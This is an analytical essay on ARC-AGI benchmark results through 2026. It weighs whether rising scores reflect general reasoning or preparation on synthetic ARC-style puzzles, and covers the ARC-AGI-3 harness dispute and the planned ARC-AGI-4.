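ARC Prize's claim that new ideas were needed is also hard to settle, but the evidence from 2025 mostly goes against it. Test-time training had already won the 2024 contest, and refinement loops were also older than the new test. Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and revise thousands of programs per task in June 2024, and Berman used an evolutionary version that December. Better models and more careful engineering raised scores with these existing methods from single digits to above 50%.

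By December 2025, ARC Prize had come to consider the remaining accuracy gap "primarily bottlenecked by engineering", but it still thought that closing the efficiency gap required new science. A year later, four teams passed 85% within the contest's efficiency limits. Either someone found the new science within that year, or engineering was enough to close the efficiency gap too. Which explanation is right depends on how original the winning methods turn out to be.

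Forecasters did better on a narrower question, the winning score in the 2025 contest. In Good Judgment Open's public forecast, *What will be the level of accuracy achieved*, the crowd gave a 54% chance to a score between 20% and 30%, and NVARC won with 24.03%.

The LessWrong critique predicted that no AI score would exceed 95%. None of the scores above does, but Claude Opus 5 reached exactly 95% on the Public Evaluation set. ARC Prize's task-by-task results show that the model solved 114 of the 120 tasks at its maximum setting. At its high setting it solved 109, including three that it missed at maximum, so the two runs together solved 117, or 97.5%. Pooling two runs gives the model extra attempts and wouldn't count as an official score. But it suggests that the model could have solved at least three of the six tasks it missed at maximum, so a later score may exceed 95%.

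## Do the higher scores show general reasoning or preparation for the test?

The higher scores probably show both. AI systems became much better at working out unfamiliar rules, but at least some of them had also trained on material in ARC's format. Nobody has measured how many points that training added.

### What the gap was meant to measure

At the launch, ARC Prize defined AGI as the point when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The foundation added that scaling up models doesn't by itself close the gap between people and AI on such tasks.

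Under this definition, a single benchmark can show that AI falls short of AGI, but not that AI has reached it. If its puzzles really were easy for people, ARC-AGI-2 showed a gap between people and AI in March 2025. The high scores of 2026 closed the gap on those puzzles, but they don't show whether other tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, one system had already passed 70% on ARC-AGI-2, but no leading model reached 1% on the new test. In 2025, The Decoder reported Chollet's view that solving ARC is a necessary step towards AGI but doesn't amount to AGI.

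### How a model could prepare for hidden puzzles

ARC Prize had relied on hidden tasks to catch overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. By January 2026, in *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation had concluded that hidden tasks were no longer enough. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get around them without ever seeing one:

1. The hidden tasks resemble the published ones, because ARC Prize matched the evaluation sets on purpose.
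2. A model generates new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them.
3. Software checks the solutions, which is easy for ARC because a grid is either right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on its successful reasoning and repeats the process, up to millions of puzzles.

After that much practice, most hidden tasks would resemble something the model had already seen, so it could solve them with little or none of the adaptation the test is supposed to measure.

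Contest teams such as NVARC openly train on synthetic puzzles, so the method is practical. But covering the whole range of ARC-AGI-2 is harder than producing many puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) presents 95,993 synthetic tasks for training open models and lists what they lack. None has an output grid larger than its input, and only 0.2% keep the same output shape across all their examples, compared with 20% of the real evaluation tasks. Symbol keys in the synthetic tasks always appear in a 10-cell strip at the border, so a model needs to learn how to read it only once, whereas in real tasks the key takes a new form every time.

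### The colour-code evidence

ARC Prize's main evidence comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6. A lucky guess is unlikely, since a model picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

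The model's training data must have included ARC material, and the model must have recognised the format from the digits alone. The colour code is public, and a model could have learned it from the published tasks, other people's code or papers about the benchmark, so this doesn't mean the model had learned any hidden answers. The quotation also doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of similar puzzles.

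ARC Prize said that overfitting was happening "accidentally or intentionally", but acknowledged that it couldn't tell which or quantify the effect. The colour code isn't enough to show that overfitting was happening at all. Knowing the format could add many points to a score or almost none.

The evidence of training on ARC data is firmer for an earlier model, OpenAI's o3 preview. Chollet reported that OpenAI had trained it on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. This broke no rule, but it gave the model prior exposure to a format that was new to most people in the human study.

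### Why preparation is unlikely to explain everything

Every task has its own rule, and Chen's 91.25% came from the fully hidden Private Evaluation set, so leaked answers can't explain the score. Training on similar puzzles still could, because hiding the test set doesn't prevent it.

Familiarity with the format also wasn't enough for a high score in 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, says the main difference between the two versions of the test is the number of steps per rule, which rose from an average of 1.3 to 2.7. The systems it compared on both versions knew the format, yet individual commercial models scored 40% to 63% lower on the second, and contest winners 70% to 77% lower. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored only about seven points lower on the second version. This smaller drop could come from better reasoning or from more practice on long rules.

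ARC-AGI-2's makers credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence". They say such a model can adapt to tasks that differ from those it was trained on, if it has enough knowledge of the field and a reliable way to check its answers. Human reasoning, they say, isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way.

Adults have decades of experience with objects, pictures and games, so both people and AI come to the puzzles prepared to some degree. But practising on a million coloured grids is much closer to studying for the test than a lifetime of general experience is.

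Results outside the benchmark also count against the idea that the models only learned to do puzzles. Faisal reports that ARC Prize, in announcing its 2026 results, cited OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Nobody can produce such proofs by practising on grids. But they do fit the makers' narrower claim, because mathematics has a huge literature to learn from and proofs that a computer can check.

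### Tests that could tell the difference

Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks is a simple check for memorisation. At its maximum setting, Claude Opus 5 did better on the public set than on the hidden Semi-Private set by only five or six tasks. If both sets were equally hard for the model, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. So there is little sign that it had memorised public answers. But this comparison can't detect the preparation ARC Prize describes, because practising on similar puzzles would raise both scores.

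*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public tasks of both ARC versions dropped substantially when the usual digits were replaced with other symbols. The rules of the puzzles were the same, so part of the model's score had depended on the familiar notation. This is the best evidence so far that the high scores overstate general ability. It doesn't show that training on ARC is the cause, because language models see far more tables of numbers than tables of arbitrary symbols and may handle digits better for that reason.

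The same researchers also asked models to state the rule behind each answer on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 basic concepts. Given the grids as text and a single attempt, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the outputs right, compared with 73% for people who saw the grids as pictures. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example, but it relied on the order of numbers that only label colours, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

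Those models are older than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-2. A system that solves 90% of hidden puzzles probably doesn't rely much on accidental patterns, because a rule based on such patterns will often fail on the test input, as Gemini's did.

A change of format can also make a model look worse than it is. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the puzzles as images, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could run Python code. Yet models given images still stated the intended rule in a substantial share of cases. They often misjudged the size of the grid or failed to apply a rule they had correctly identified.

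*PotARCin* (2026) tested whether models could do more with a puzzle's rule than draw one grid. It set five further exercises for each puzzle: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew 89.1% of the grids correctly but passed all five exercises on only 58.2% of the puzzles. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 87.6% and 37.6%.

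These drops are less severe than they look. Gemini passed each exercise between 76% and 88% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would have passed all five on only 40% of tasks. It actually passed all five on 58.2%, so its failures were concentrated in certain puzzles, as you would expect if it had understood some rules thoroughly and others poorly.

### The gap between open and closed models

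Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were far behind closed models for much of 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in June, while Claude Opus 5, a closed model, scored 90.4% in July. All developers had access to the same public puzzles, so those puzzles alone can't explain the gap. The closed models may have reasoned better, or their developers may have paid for much more practice on synthetic puzzles.

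The gap then narrowed quickly. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, that open-weight model, dated 31 July, scored 61.4% on the Semi-Private set for $0.04 per task. It was 29 points behind Claude Opus 5, but only 8.5 points behind on the first version of the test. A rise this fast could reflect general reasoning or preparation for the test. Researchers can run their own tests on an open-weight model, such as training it further on ARC-like puzzles and measuring how many points that adds.

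A cleaner test would use puzzles written after a model had finished training, by designers who hadn't worked on the earlier sets. ARC Prize similarly decided that future hidden tasks should differ in kind from the published ones.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a second trial

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026 with a claim much like the one for ARC-AGI-2, that people could solve 100% of the games while AI scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%.

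The 100% was again a two-person score. The AI score measures efficiency by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. If a good human player needs 10 actions for a level and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that, on this scale, the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

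Even so, the gap at launch was real. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every such game at human efficiency would have scored 6.7%, and the leading models scored far below that.

Scores then rose even faster than they had on ARC-AGI-2. The March score in the table below is from *ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from The Decoder, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal. The two right-hand columns refer to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

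| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The dispute over the harness, ARC Prize's testing software, began with a complaint from OpenAI in July. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two general settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old history instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings were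 fair as long as they hadn't been developed for the test, though he saw "a potential parity issue" in giving each company its own. ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model writes, and one from the provider's adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

The adapter used for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score contains no strategies for the games. It lets the model remember what it has already worked out, as a human player would, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the software for the result. By contrast, with a harness that Duke University researchers built for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The adapter scores are therefore good evidence of what a model can do, while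 the standard scores are better for comparing companies.

ARC-AGI-3 is also a better test than ARC-AGI-2 of whether high scores come from preparation. Only 25 games are public, and ARC Prize deliberately made the 110 hidden games different from them. It also checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would mean the games were too alike. GPT-6 Astra, running with the adapter, still used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan its moves.

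Some doubt remains, because a company could still train a model on large numbers of synthetic games, and ARC Prize can't inspect the training data of closed models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the model's use of explicit symbolic rules, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. But he called the robustness of that ability "THE key question" and expected many problems in open-ended, real-world tasks.

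### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving target

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Each new version invites the objection that the target keeps moving, and that no result will ever count as success if the foundation can always design another test that AI fails. The makers accept that the target moves. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target", and Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

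This reply is fair because the makers held that view before ARC-AGI-2 came out, so they didn't adopt it to explain away high scores. Their claim can also be proven wrong, if designers keep looking for such tasks and stop finding them. But the makers have to keep the meaning of "easy for humans" constant, and their two-person threshold already admits puzzles that most people fail. Having new ideas may be hard for most people too. If ordinary participants struggle with ARC-AGI-4, low AI scores on it won't show the kind of gap the foundation defined in 2025.

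AI has also progressed faster on each new version. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until the o3 preview. AI passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from below 1% to 62.7% on the standard harness, or 99.9% with the adapter, in just over five months. Part of the acceleration may come from companies paying more attention to the benchmark, since four major AI developers were reporting ARC scores by the end of 2025. But the makers' definition depends on how hard it is to find tasks that people can do and AI can't, and by that measure the gap has been closing faster with each version.
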